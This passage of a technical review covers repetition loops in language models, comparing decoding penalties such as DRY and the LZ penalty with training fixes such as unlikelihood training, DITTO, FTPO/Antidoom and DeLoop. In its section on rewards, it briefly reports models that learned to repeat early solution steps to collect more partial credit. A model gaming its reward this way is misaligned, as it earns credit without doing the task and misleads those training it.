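| −6 and −7 | 73% | 31% | 50% | 71% |

Hollows measured how much this matters in practice. Five models each continued 200 Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens under greedy decoding, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs produced identical text without a penalty and with a presence penalty of 1. With the multiplicative penalty at 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, depending on the model.

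Those percentages overstate how often the zero changes a decision, because once two texts diverge, nearly all their later tokens differ too. But on four of the five models, the median first difference came within the first ten tokens.

Real models also differ widely in the range of their logits. Among tokens that had already appeared, Hollows found positive logits in 17% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A recommended penalty of 1.2 therefore has a different effect on each model. Users can tune the penalty for their own model, but its strength may still vary within a text. GPT-2's highest logit ranged from roughly −230 to 150 at different points in the text. A penalty of 1.3 lowers a logit of −230 by 69 and a logit of 150 by about 35.

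But the flawed version is the common one. Hollows found it in transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and twelve other programs for running models. One of them, Ollama, applies it by default with θ = 1.1.

A simple repair is to convert the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the log-probabilities, as the last column of the table shows. They are never positive, so the rule always multiplies them by θ, which is equivalent to raising the token's probability to the power θ before rescaling. However, this has almost no effect on a token that is nearly certain. In the bridge loop, "river" has a probability of 97.3%, and applying a penalty of 1.3 to its log-probability leaves it at 97.3% after rescaling.

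Hollows looked for settings of the repaired penalty that reduced repetition as much as the ordinary one. To match an ordinary penalty of 1.1, six of seven models needed values between 1.74 and 6.63, and the seventh could not match it. Four of the seven could not match an ordinary penalty of 1.15 with any value up to 10. For stronger suppression, Hollows recommends subtracting a constant. The ordinary penalty can suppress repetition more strongly than the repaired one, but at 1.3 it also ruins most structured output.

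### How DRY works

DRY keeps the subtraction but applies it only to tokens that would continue a repeated sequence. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released it in 2024 for text-generation-webui, a program for running models locally, and llama.cpp and ExLlamaV2 have since adopted it. Before each new token, it takes three steps:

1. It searches the text for earlier places where the most recent tokens occurred in the same order.
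2. For each place, it records the length of the match and the token that came next. If the same token followed several matches, it uses the longest.
3. If the match is at least two tokens long, it subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(length − 2) from the logit of that token. All other logits stay the same.

Users can change the 2, 0.8 and 1.75, which are defaults. With these defaults, the penalty is 1.4 for a match of three tokens, 4.3 for five and 23 for eight. The table shows how the penalty grows as a model writes a second copy of "The bridge crosses the river." and starts a third.

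| Next token in the loop | Length of the match before it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The (second copy) | 0 | 0 |
| bridge | 1 | 0 |
| crosses | 2 | 0.8 |
| the | 3 | 1.4 |
| river | 4 | 2.5 |
| . | 5 | 4.3 |
| The (third copy) | 6 | 7.5 |
| bridge | 7 | 13.1 |
| crosses | 8 | 23.0 |

Suppose the logit of "river" has risen from 4 to 5 by the second copy. Without a penalty, its probability would be 83%. DRY lowers it to 30% and raises the probability of "valley" to 47%. If the model still writes "river" and the loop continues, "river" follows a match of ten tokens in the third copy, and its penalty is 70. In a new sentence about swimming in the river, DRY doesn't penalize "river" unless the words just before it have also appeared together earlier.

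This scheme can penalise repetition that a text's format requires. In a script or a chat transcript, the same speaker's name followed by a colon may open every other line, and a table repeats its separators in every row. DRY therefore has a list of sequence breakers, which by default includes the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match cannot extend back past a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves.

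*Don't Repeat Yourself* tests the breakers with prompts that ask for tables and dialogues. DRY penalised a format-required token at 1.2% of steps with the breakers and 28.4% without them, although repetition fell slightly further without them. The breakers also limit the penalty by limiting the length of a match. If each copy of the bridge sentence were on its own line, no match could be longer than five tokens and no penalty larger than 4.3. This is why DRY doesn't stop some loops of short lines.

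### What the tests of DRY found

*Don't Repeat Yourself*, published in August 2026, is the first controlled evaluation of the method. Weidmann is its first author, though a colleague designed and ran the experiments. The main test covers 16,566 outputs of up to 256 tokens from three open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts include long chats, stories, planted loops, structured text and requests to copy a passage exactly.

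The main measure is the suffix-extension rate, the share of generated tokens that extend a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. DRY lowered it from 0.124 to 0.065, a 47% reduction.

| Rule | Extends a match of 4 or more | Extends a match of 8 or more | Mean loop-free length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.124 | 0.069 | 100 |
| Placebo | 0.121 | 0.069 | 88 |
| Presence penalty | 0.112 | 0.064 | 99 |
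| Frequency penalty | 0.097 | 0.056 | 135 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.083 | 0.047 | 137 |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.013 | 107 |
| No-repeat 4-grams | 0.043 | 0 | 102 |

The placebo intervened as often as DRY but penalised randomly chosen tokens. It had almost no effect, so disturbing the logits is not enough to stop loops. This is a weak test, however, because most tokens in the vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next, and lowering their logits further has little effect.

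The main measure, the suffix-extension rate, also favours DRY, because DRY penalises the same tokens that raise it. The researchers tuned every method to minimise this rate on a separate set of prompts. The average rate also includes prompts that call for repetition, where a lower rate may be a fault. DRY was only slightly better than no penalty on mean loop-free length, while the multiplicative and frequency penalties did much better.

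The human study is more persuasive because the raters did not use the suffix-extension rate. Three people judged each of 600 pairs of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which method had produced which. On avoiding loops, they preferred DRY to no penalty in 48% of comparisons, rated the two equal in 45% and preferred no penalty in 7%. They found no clear difference between the two in fluency or formatting. On formatting, they preferred DRY to a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 in 64% of comparisons and preferred the multiplicative penalty in 8%. They often remarked that the multiplicative penalty had broken bulleted lists or got speakers' names wrong.

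DRY had a similar effect on larger models. Across 4,500 outputs per model, it lowered the suffix-extension rate from 0.088 to 0.042 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 0.076 to 0.039 on GPT-OSS-120B. Both models were compressed to 4 bits per weight, which tends to make repetition worse. The multiplicative penalty reduced the rate by about half as much as DRY did.

Chen and Wang tested DRY independently and counted complete loops, which makes their result easier to interpret. They generated 1,780 outputs from three models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, using the sampling settings that the models' developers recommend, and found 233 loops. When they generated the same number of outputs with DRY, they found 109. All of these contained a breaker at least once every eight tokens, so DRY had eliminated the loops with longer unbroken stretches.

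The method slows generation only slightly. On Llama 3.2-3B, it increased the time per token by 0.4% with 4,096 tokens of context and by 2.6% with 128,000, less than the multiplicative penalty in both cases. However, it can lower accuracy in mathematics and interfere with copying that the user asked for.

### A penalty derived from compression

DRY's exponential formula works, but it isn't derived from theory. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) derives a penalty from data compression instead. The paper mainly addresses open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, which loop so readily at low temperatures that users generally have to run them at 0.5 to 0.7 or higher. At those temperatures, the same question can produce different reasoning each time, which makes faults hard to reproduce and rules the models out for applications that need a fixed output for each input.

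Ginart and colleagues found that the usual penalties work poorly on long reasoning. The frequency penalty does not adjust for the length of the text. At a setting of 0.3, the comma's logit has fallen by 30 after 100 commas, so the model can hardly use commas. Eventually the text breaks down, and the model typically repeats one token until its penalty grows too large, then repeats another.

A stronger multiplicative penalty can cause the repetition it is meant to prevent. With the penalty θ set to 1.5, more than 60% of QwQ-32B's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, contained degenerate repetition at every temperature tested.

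Their alternative builds on LZ77, a 1977 compression method that replaces a repeated string with a pointer giving the string's length and its distance back in the text. In the variant they use, a pointer takes log2(length) + log2(distance) + 1 bits, while a token with no earlier copy takes log2(vocabulary size) + 1 bits. A token that continues a repeat adds very few bits, because it only lengthens an existing pointer.

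The LZ penalty calculates how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text. It multiplies this number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's logit, so tokens that are harder to compress gain more. Terms that are the same for every candidate drop out because they do not affect the softmax. This leaves three cases, shown here for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, where L is the length of the current match and D is the distance back.

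| Candidate token | Bits | Example | Change to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the 512-token search window | log2(vocabulary size) | any such token | +2.5 |
| In the window, but does not extend the match | log2(D) | last used 100 tokens ago | +1.0 |
| Extends the match | log2(1 + (D − L − 1) / (L × D)) − 1 | a 5-token match 100 tokens back | −0.1 |

In the example, the token that would continue the repeat loses about 2.7 relative to a token absent from the window, and 1.1 relative to a word last used 100 tokens ago. Longer matches add very little. The number of bits in the last row cannot fall below −1, so with these settings the penalty never shifts one token relative to another by more than about 2.7, which DRY exceeds once a match reaches five tokens.

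Ginart and colleagues tested this penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models answered questions from GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. The penalty nearly eliminated degenerate repetition at every temperature, including under greedy decoding, without reducing accuracy. The multiplicative penalty, at its best setting, still left up to about 4% of answers degenerate at low temperatures, and the frequency penalty did far worse.

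The penalty was small but still enough, which suggests that it works mainly by preventing loops. In Chen and Wang's measurements, the log-odds of a typical loop token reached 6 or more after many copies, and a shift of 2.7 could not overcome that under greedy decoding. Early in a loop, when the repeated token is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, the same shift can be enough to change which token is chosen.

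The evidence that reasoning models can now run greedily without loops is narrow. Both models tested are based on Qwen. An answer counted as degenerate only if a string occurred at least 20 times and GPT-4o also classified the text as malfunctioning, so loops with fewer repetitions did not count. The penalty's strength also has to be chosen carefully. Ginart and colleagues settled on 0.15 because 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. But the same setting worked for both models and both sets of questions, and the penalty slowed generation by only 0.03% on a 32-billion-parameter model.

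### Samplers that ignore earlier text

Many users try to prevent loops by changing the sampler instead of adding a penalty. Temperature, top-p and min-p can make a loop less likely to start, but they act only on the current probabilities, so they treat a token the model has written 50 times exactly like a new one with the same probability.

In their test with up to 200 copies of a text, Chen and Wang also calculated whether the decoder could still leave the loop at any point in the last ten copies. With top-p at 0.9, it could not do so for 71% to 100% of the 150 text spans, depending on the model. With min-p at 0.1, the range was 85% to 100%. Min-p removes more alternatives as the model becomes more confident, which is sensible when the confidence comes from knowledge, but in a loop the confidence comes from copying.

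Sampling from the full distribution locked none of the spans, but a model that can leave a loop may still leave it too late. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 structured outputs, such as lists and tables. With the recommended settings, 59 looped until they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens. With truncation off and the temperature still at 0.6, 53 did. Also raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same increase in temperature reduced the number from 40 to 0.

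Llama-3.1-8B gave worse answers at temperature 1, where only 23% of its outputs contained at least 90% of the requested items, compared with 53% under the recommended settings.

A penalty can offset some of the repetition that tighter sampling causes. In a test on two small models in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, lowering the temperature to 0.7 and adding top-p at 0.9 raised the suffix-extension rate from 0.106 to 0.136. Adding DRY to the same settings lowered it to 0.079. Contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one, by contrast raised the rate from 0.124 to 0.145 in the main test.

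XTC (Exclude Top Choices) removes the most probable tokens instead of the least probable ones. Much the same group of researchers that evaluated DRY designed it to make writing less predictable (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026, *XTC*). At each step, it finds all tokens whose probability is above a threshold, such as 10%. If there are at least two, it removes all but the least likely of them, with a chosen probability. Before the bridge loop begins, "river" has a probability of 64.4% and "valley" 23.7%, so XTC can remove "river" and raise "valley" to 66.5%.

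On creative prompts, XTC reduced the share of repeated three-word sequences by 27% to 47% across four models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Human raters preferred its outputs for creativity in 62.3% of cases. XTC may also prevent some loops from starting, because it steers the model away from its most obvious continuation, but the share of repeated three-word sequences is a poor measure of that.

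XTC cannot end an established loop, because it does nothing when only one token is above the threshold. Once copying has raised "river" to 97.3%, no other token can reach the 10% threshold, so XTC leaves the distribution unchanged.

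## The case for training loops out of the model

A repetition penalty doesn't change the model's own scores, so the decoder has to apply the correction again at the next repetition and in every later text. People who favour training regard this as treating a symptom. Liquid AI calls the usual penalty "a band-aid solution" that can also degrade performance. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) made a similar objection to sampling and n-gram blocking, because both leave the model's probabilities wrong.

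An experiment with agents supports the objection. Agents are language models that work through a task by calling software tools, and they often repeat a call whose result they already have. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on the open model Qwen3-8B with a program that refused every duplicate call and returned the earlier result. The agent still proposed a duplicate in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the program. After training against such loops, it proposed one in 13.6%.

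Training can also act earlier than a penalty such as DRY, by lowering the score of the first token of a repeat. DRY cannot respond until the model has repeated at least two tokens, and by then copying has begun to make the rest of the span more probable. The fix is also stored in the weights, so it is present even in programs that give users no control over decoding.

### The first training methods

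Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective for loops. Ordinary training puts little weight on which token ranks first, even though greedy decoding always picks that token. Training also never scores text that the model itself wrote. In their tests, the model's top prediction repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word in human text.

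Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the loss. For each token c that the model should not write next, it adds:

−log(1 − probability of c)

This term grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. For "river" at 97.3% it is 3.62, and at 64.4% it is 1.03.

In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are all those that appeared earlier in the training text, except the correct next one, so repetition that the human author used is not penalised. In the sequence-level version, the model continues a 50-token opening for 100 tokens under greedy decoding, and the loss penalises each token in its own output that belongs to a repeated n-gram. Sequence-level training took only 1,500 updates, about half of which used this loss.

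With both versions, the share of duplicate 4-grams under greedy decoding fell from 44.2% to 5.8%. Under beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, it fell from 52.3% to 1.3%, close to the 0.6% in human text. However, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly from 25.64 to 26.72.

Crowdworkers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons. It is less certain that training beat the decoding fixes. Crowdworkers preferred the trained model's text to text produced with top-p sampling in 59% of comparisons and with 4-gram blocking in 60%, but neither result was statistically significant. Language researchers, who gave fewer ratings, preferred the trained model's text in 83% and 74% of these comparisons respectively.

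Xu and colleagues then found that unlikelihood training had not removed the self-reinforcement effect. Their own method, DITTO, trains directly against it. It takes a sentence from the training corpus, repeats it until it fills the model's input of 1,536 tokens, and applies this loss to every token after the first copy:

−log(1 − |p(n) − λ × p(n − 1)|)

Here p(n) is the token's probability in copy n, and p(n − 1) is its probability in the copy before. With λ at 0.5, the loss is zero when each copy is half as probable as the last. If "river" starts at 64.4%, its targets in the next three copies are 32.2%, 16.1% and 8.1%. DITTO mixes these artificial loops in equal parts with ordinary text, so that the model can still learn useful repetition.

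Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the same kind of model under greedy decoding. MAUVE, in the last column, measures how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Duplicate 4-grams | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
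| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training at both levels removed the most repetition, but the resulting text usually had little to do with its opening. Human judges preferred DITTO's text to this text in 65% of comparisons. DITTO also made the model better at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. But its text still contained duplicate 4-grams at twenty times the human rate, perhaps because DITTO trains only on whole repeated sentences.

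The best value of λ was 0.5 for continuing Wikipedia articles and a milder 0.9 for summarising news. In the summarising test, Xu and colleagues also kept a decoding rule that banned repeated 3-grams, and DITTO still improved the summaries slightly.

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, proposed a different cause. In GPT-2, the vectors for the tokens of a sentence point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.95, where 1 means identical directions. They argued that a model with such similar vectors will naturally repeat tokens. Their contrastive training adds a loss for every pair of positions in a text:

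max(0, ρ − 1 + similarity of the two vectors)

With the margin ρ at 0.5, for example, a pair of vectors adds to the loss only if their similarity is above 0.5, so training spreads the vectors apart.

Training alone reduced the share of duplicate 4-grams under greedy decoding only from 62.05% to 60.17%. Combining the training with a new decoding rule, contrastive search, reduced the share to 0.31%, compared with 0.28% for human text. Contrastive search takes the most probable candidates and lowers each one's score according to its similarity to the most similar earlier token. Without the training, contrastive search reached only 32.44%, because it lowered every candidate's score by almost the same amount.

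*Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) then found that GPT-2 Large did about as well without the contrastive training, since its vectors were already well spread, but GPT-2 Small still needed it. The method began as a training fix, but the result for the larger model supports using a decoding rule.

### From overused phrases to single-token training

The method now used against loops came from *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), which studied words and phrases that a model overuses across many separate texts. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. DRY cannot address this overuse, because it compares a text only with itself.

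One decoding fix is a sampler that waits until the model has written a banned phrase, then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It removed every banned phrase without harming the writing, but it cut tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The sampler's corrections were then used as training data so that the model could learn to avoid the phrases without this slowdown.

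Each training example ends in the middle of a text. In one, a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected next token is "Elara", and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", all of which the model itself considered plausible. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) changes the model's preference at this one position. Its loss has three terms:

- **Preference.** If a chosen token leads the rejected one by Δ logits, it contributes w × log(1 + e^(m − Δ)). The margin m is 2 by default. The weight w is (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1, so a token that leads by the full margin contributes nothing.
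- **Target tether.** The logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can move a short distance from their original values at no cost. Beyond that, the loss grows with the square of the excess.
- **Non-target tether.** Any change in the logit of another token adds its square to the loss.

The tethers act on logits because probabilities must add up to 1. If "Elara" becomes less probable, other tokens must become more probable, even if their logits haven't changed. A tether on probabilities would therefore adjust logits that need no correction.

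Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. They used each method to train Gemma 3 12B on the same single-token examples, with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 banned patterns. FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns and kept the writing score within about one point of the original 67.8 out of 100. DPO removed 81% to 82% and lowered the score by 5 to 13 points. GPT-5 graded the writing, and human readers have not yet confirmed the difference. DPO probably lowered the score more because it keeps pushing the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens apart after the preferred token has become more likely.

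### Antidoom, the recipe for loops

In July 2026, Liquid AI adapted FTPO to repetition loops under the name Antidoom, with Paech as the main writer. The recipe has six steps:

1. Generate answers at low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops.
2. Find the answers that loop, and cut each one just before the first token of the first repeat.
3. Reject that token, and choose up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own top predictions.
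4. Thin out the examples that reject the most common tokens.
5. Train only at the cut, for one pass through the examples, while the tethers hold the other logits near their original values.
6. Stop early, when the chosen tokens are ahead of the rejected one about 35% of the time.

The fourth step protects useful words. In an early checkpoint of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" began 11.4% of loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. A reasoning model uses these words when it changes approach or checks a result, and Liquid AI found that suppressing them too strongly degraded reasoning.

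Suppose a model writes "The bridge crosses the river." and then repeats the sentence four times. The training example keeps only the first copy. "The", which began the second copy, is the rejected token, and "It" and "Beyond" might be the chosen ones. The table shows how the logits could change, with probabilities calculated over these three tokens only. The constants in the calculation below come from *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred models that used the method.

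| Token | Role | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | rejected | 5 | 4 | 66.5% | 32.9% |
| It | chosen | 4 | 4.4 | 24.5% | 49.1% |
| Beyond | chosen | 3 | 3.4 | 9.0% | 18.0% |

At the start, "It" trails "The" by 1 and contributes log(1 + e^3), or 3.05. "Beyond" trails by 2 and contributes 4.02, so the preference term averages 3.53. After the change, "It" leads by 0.4, its weight falls to 0.8, and the average drops to 2.05. The tether doesn't penalize movement of up to 0.5. Only "The" has moved further, which adds just 0.004 to the loss. Greedy decoding now chooses "It" instead of "The", so the second copy never begins.

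One of the two chosen tokens is now more probable than "The", a share of 50%. Antidoom stops training when this share averages about 35%, so most alternatives are still less probable than the rejected token. That can be enough, because greedy decoding picks a different token as soon as one alternative is more probable than the rejected one.

FTPO training cannot set these logits one by one because it adjusts weights that the model uses in every context. Its value depends on whether the change carries over to texts outside the training set. FTPO makes the model less likely to enter a loop, but unlike DITTO, it has no loss term that directly weakens the self-reinforcement that follows if the model enters one anyway.

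Liquid AI reports that after training, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. For the LFM checkpoint, collecting about 20,000 examples took roughly an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

Benchmark scores rose on both models. Liquid AI attributes the LFM gains entirely to the reduction in loops, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming. Results at different temperatures support this. Before training, a higher temperature reduced loops and improved the LFM checkpoint's scores. After training, both models did best close to greedy decoding and got worse near a temperature of 1. Some of the benefit attributed to higher temperatures in reasoning models may therefore come from avoiding loops.

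All these figures are the developer's own and cover two small models, so whether the method yields finished answers elsewhere needs independent tests.

### FTPO in Jais 3

*Jais 3*, published in November 2026 by a team from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras and Inception42, applied the recipe to models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The team placed FTPO between supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates. Each model trained on about 11,000 examples from its own loops, with the same loss and optimiser settings at every size.

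The team tested each model on 3,061 new prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with up to 22,000 tokens per answer. The table shows the share of answers with loops after each stage.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
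| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B (mixture of experts) | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

FTPO also removed the link between loops and low temperature. Before FTPO, the 7B model looped on 18.8% of answers at a temperature of 0.1 and on 7.7% at 0.6. Afterwards, it looped on between 1.1% and 1.9% of answers at all three temperatures tested, and slightly more often as the temperature increased. The model's average score on Arabic benchmarks rose by about two points.

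This evidence is much broader than Liquid AI's, which came from two models, and the evaluation prompts did not overlap with the training prompts. But the team measured loops with the same detector that had selected the training examples. The detector misses collapsed lists and self-correction loops, so the rates in the table exclude them. The team also deliberately chose temperatures that would stress the models. Loops would have been less common to begin with at the temperatures it recommends, 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English.

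### Preferences between whole answers

Before Antidoom, Liquid AI trained against loops by comparing complete answers. *Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes the method for a small reasoning model. The model wrote six answers to each prompt, five with sampling and one greedily, and another language model scored them. DPO used the best answer as the preferred one and, if any answer looped, used a looping answer as the rejected one regardless of its score. Reinforcement learning followed, with a penalty on repeated n-grams early in the run.

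| Stage | Answers with loops |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning barely changed the loop rate, although its examples contained no loops. In Jais 3, it raised the rate in all six models. Good examples show a model what to write but never lower the probability of a loop that the model would produce by itself. Welleck and colleagues had made a similar argument about pretraining. In *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, Labonne (2026), head of pre-training at Liquid AI, expects the same problem with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Labonne suspects that distillation from a loop-free teacher would not be enough by itself, but has not tested this.

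Comparing whole answers takes a lot of compute. Labonne puts the number of prompts at about one million, which means generating and scoring six million answers. The signal is also diffuse, because DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer as a whole, and that answer may contain thousands of sensible tokens before its loop begins. But this stage also improves answers in general, so only part of its compute should be counted as spent on preventing loops.

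### Rewards against repetition

Reinforcement learning already discourages loops to some extent, because an answer that never ends cannot earn a reward for being correct. Developers often add a direct penalty for repetition. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, uses the simplest form, the share of 3-grams that duplicate an earlier one. In three copies of the bridge sentence, ten of the sixteen 3-grams are duplicates, so the penalty would be 0.625, more than the 0.2 reward for correct formatting.

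More elaborate penalties can still miss loops. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, checks for spans of one to five tokens that repeat back to back, single tokens that make up more than 15% of the text, and runs of four or more identical characters. A repeating sentence of ten different tokens would trigger none of these checks, because the span is too long for the first and each token makes up only 10% of the text.

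*Jais 3* uses a broader penalty for its instruction-following tasks. It measures how often the most frequent word appears, repeated n-grams, duplicate sentences and how well the text compresses. It then squares the worst of the four scores and subtracts up to 0.4 from the reward. The calculation ignores text that the user asked the model to repeat. An answer with severe repetition cannot score above −0.5, even if it meets every instruction.

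Rewards can also cause repetition. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that earn partial credit for correct steps in a solution and learn to repeat the early steps to collect more. To discourage this, the paper subtracts 0.3 from the reward when the reasoning loops without reaching the exact answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training Qwen3-4B directly on its own assessments of its stories raised an n-gram repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. The paper's method, which introduces training in stages and compares answers in pairs, lowered it to 7.52.

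Liquid AI cites two drawbacks of reinforcement learning. The rewards must be carefully calibrated, and the model has to keep generating new answers throughout training, whereas FTPO collects its examples once.

### Agents that repeat actions

The DeLoop method, from October 2026, applies preference training to the agent loops described at the start of this section. An action counts as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

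Such loops become more common when the agent has to summarise its history to save space. On CodeGym, a collection of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when it summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens. Missing information explains only part of this increase, since Chen and colleagues found that in 25.2% of runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context.

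DeLoop builds its training examples from the agent's own mistakes. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, got the coordinates of one, and ran the same search twice more before marking that server as visited. Both repeated searches returned the same coordinates because the server was still unmarked. The training example contains the history before a repeated search, with the search as the rejected action and the marking as the preferred one. No person or model has to judge which action is better, and the example is usable even if the agent later fails the task.

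DPO on 8,000 such pairs gave these results on 300 new tasks with summarised histories:

| Method | Tasks with loops | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Blocking duplicate calls | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred actions only | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for loops | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

A model fine-tuned only to imitate the actions that broke loops still looped on more than a third of tasks. Training that also contrasted those actions with the rejected, looping ones removed most of the remaining loops. DeLoop cut the average number of steps per task from 15.0 to 4.7. It reduced useless repetition more than useful repetition, since the share of repeated calls that returned new information rose from 29.9% to 69.8%.

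Training mainly made the Qwen3-8B agent more efficient, since it solved almost the same share of tasks as before. Success rates rose more for the larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B also looped in 12.9% of tasks, down from 38.5%.

The results were weaker in other environments, even for a version of Qwen3-8B trained on additional examples from several kinds of task. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the share of tasks with loops fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but success also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, 83.5% of runs still looped, and success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. Success could not have fallen much in either environment because the untrained agent rarely succeeded.

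### Overtraining and new loops

Liquid AI warns that it is easy to overtrain a model against loops. Stopping at the 35% mark typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, but longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops.

Paech and colleagues showed how much FTPO depends on its safeguards. When they raised the margin from 2 to 16, the preference term effectively never switched off. Gemma 3 12B began repeating single words, and its writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6. Removing the target tether lowered the score to 39.7. A tether eight times stronger than the default preserved writing quality, but FTPO then removed only 55.9% of banned patterns, down from 84.5%.

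Large models may need extra care in training. Llama-3.3-70B was more prone to repetition after preference training, so Paech and colleagues trained only the matrix that produces its logits. This removed just 66% of the banned patterns. The 375B model in Jais 3 did not have this trouble with loops, but the team left most of its weights frozen because they did not train its routed experts, the specialised parts that process only some tokens.

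Even a successful round of training may not be enough, because once the model avoids the tokens that used to begin its loops, other tokens can start loops elsewhere. Liquid AI has found it helpful to collect new examples and train again.

Later training may also bring the loops back. The Jais 3 models started from finished K2 Horizon models, the small ones of which had already been trained with FTPO. After further pretraining on Arabic and English, the 0.9B Jais 3 model looped on 30.0% of answers, so any benefit from the earlier FTPO did not last.

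Liquid AI still combines training with a penalty. Its documentation for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, the model whose loop rate fell to 0.36%, sets a multiplicative penalty of 1.05, as does the sample code for the released LFM2.5-2.6B in *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (Liquid AI). The setting is mild and would lower a logit of 7 only to 6.67.

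## Where loops come from and when a penalty can end one

Training against loops and a decoding penalty can be useful together because a loop forms only when the model starts to repeat itself and then fails to stop. Studies of how loops start mostly attribute them to what the model has learned, while studies of why they continue give more weight to the decoding rule, which can make a likely repeat certain.

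### Students that loop more than their teachers

Distillation provides some of the best evidence that loops come from the model. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, with 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as a loop if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. They used no repetition penalty and kept each model's default truncation.

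Under greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30% of answers and its teacher, QwQ-32B, on 4%. A student of the same teacher with 7 billion parameters looped on 10%. The rate also fell with size among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion.

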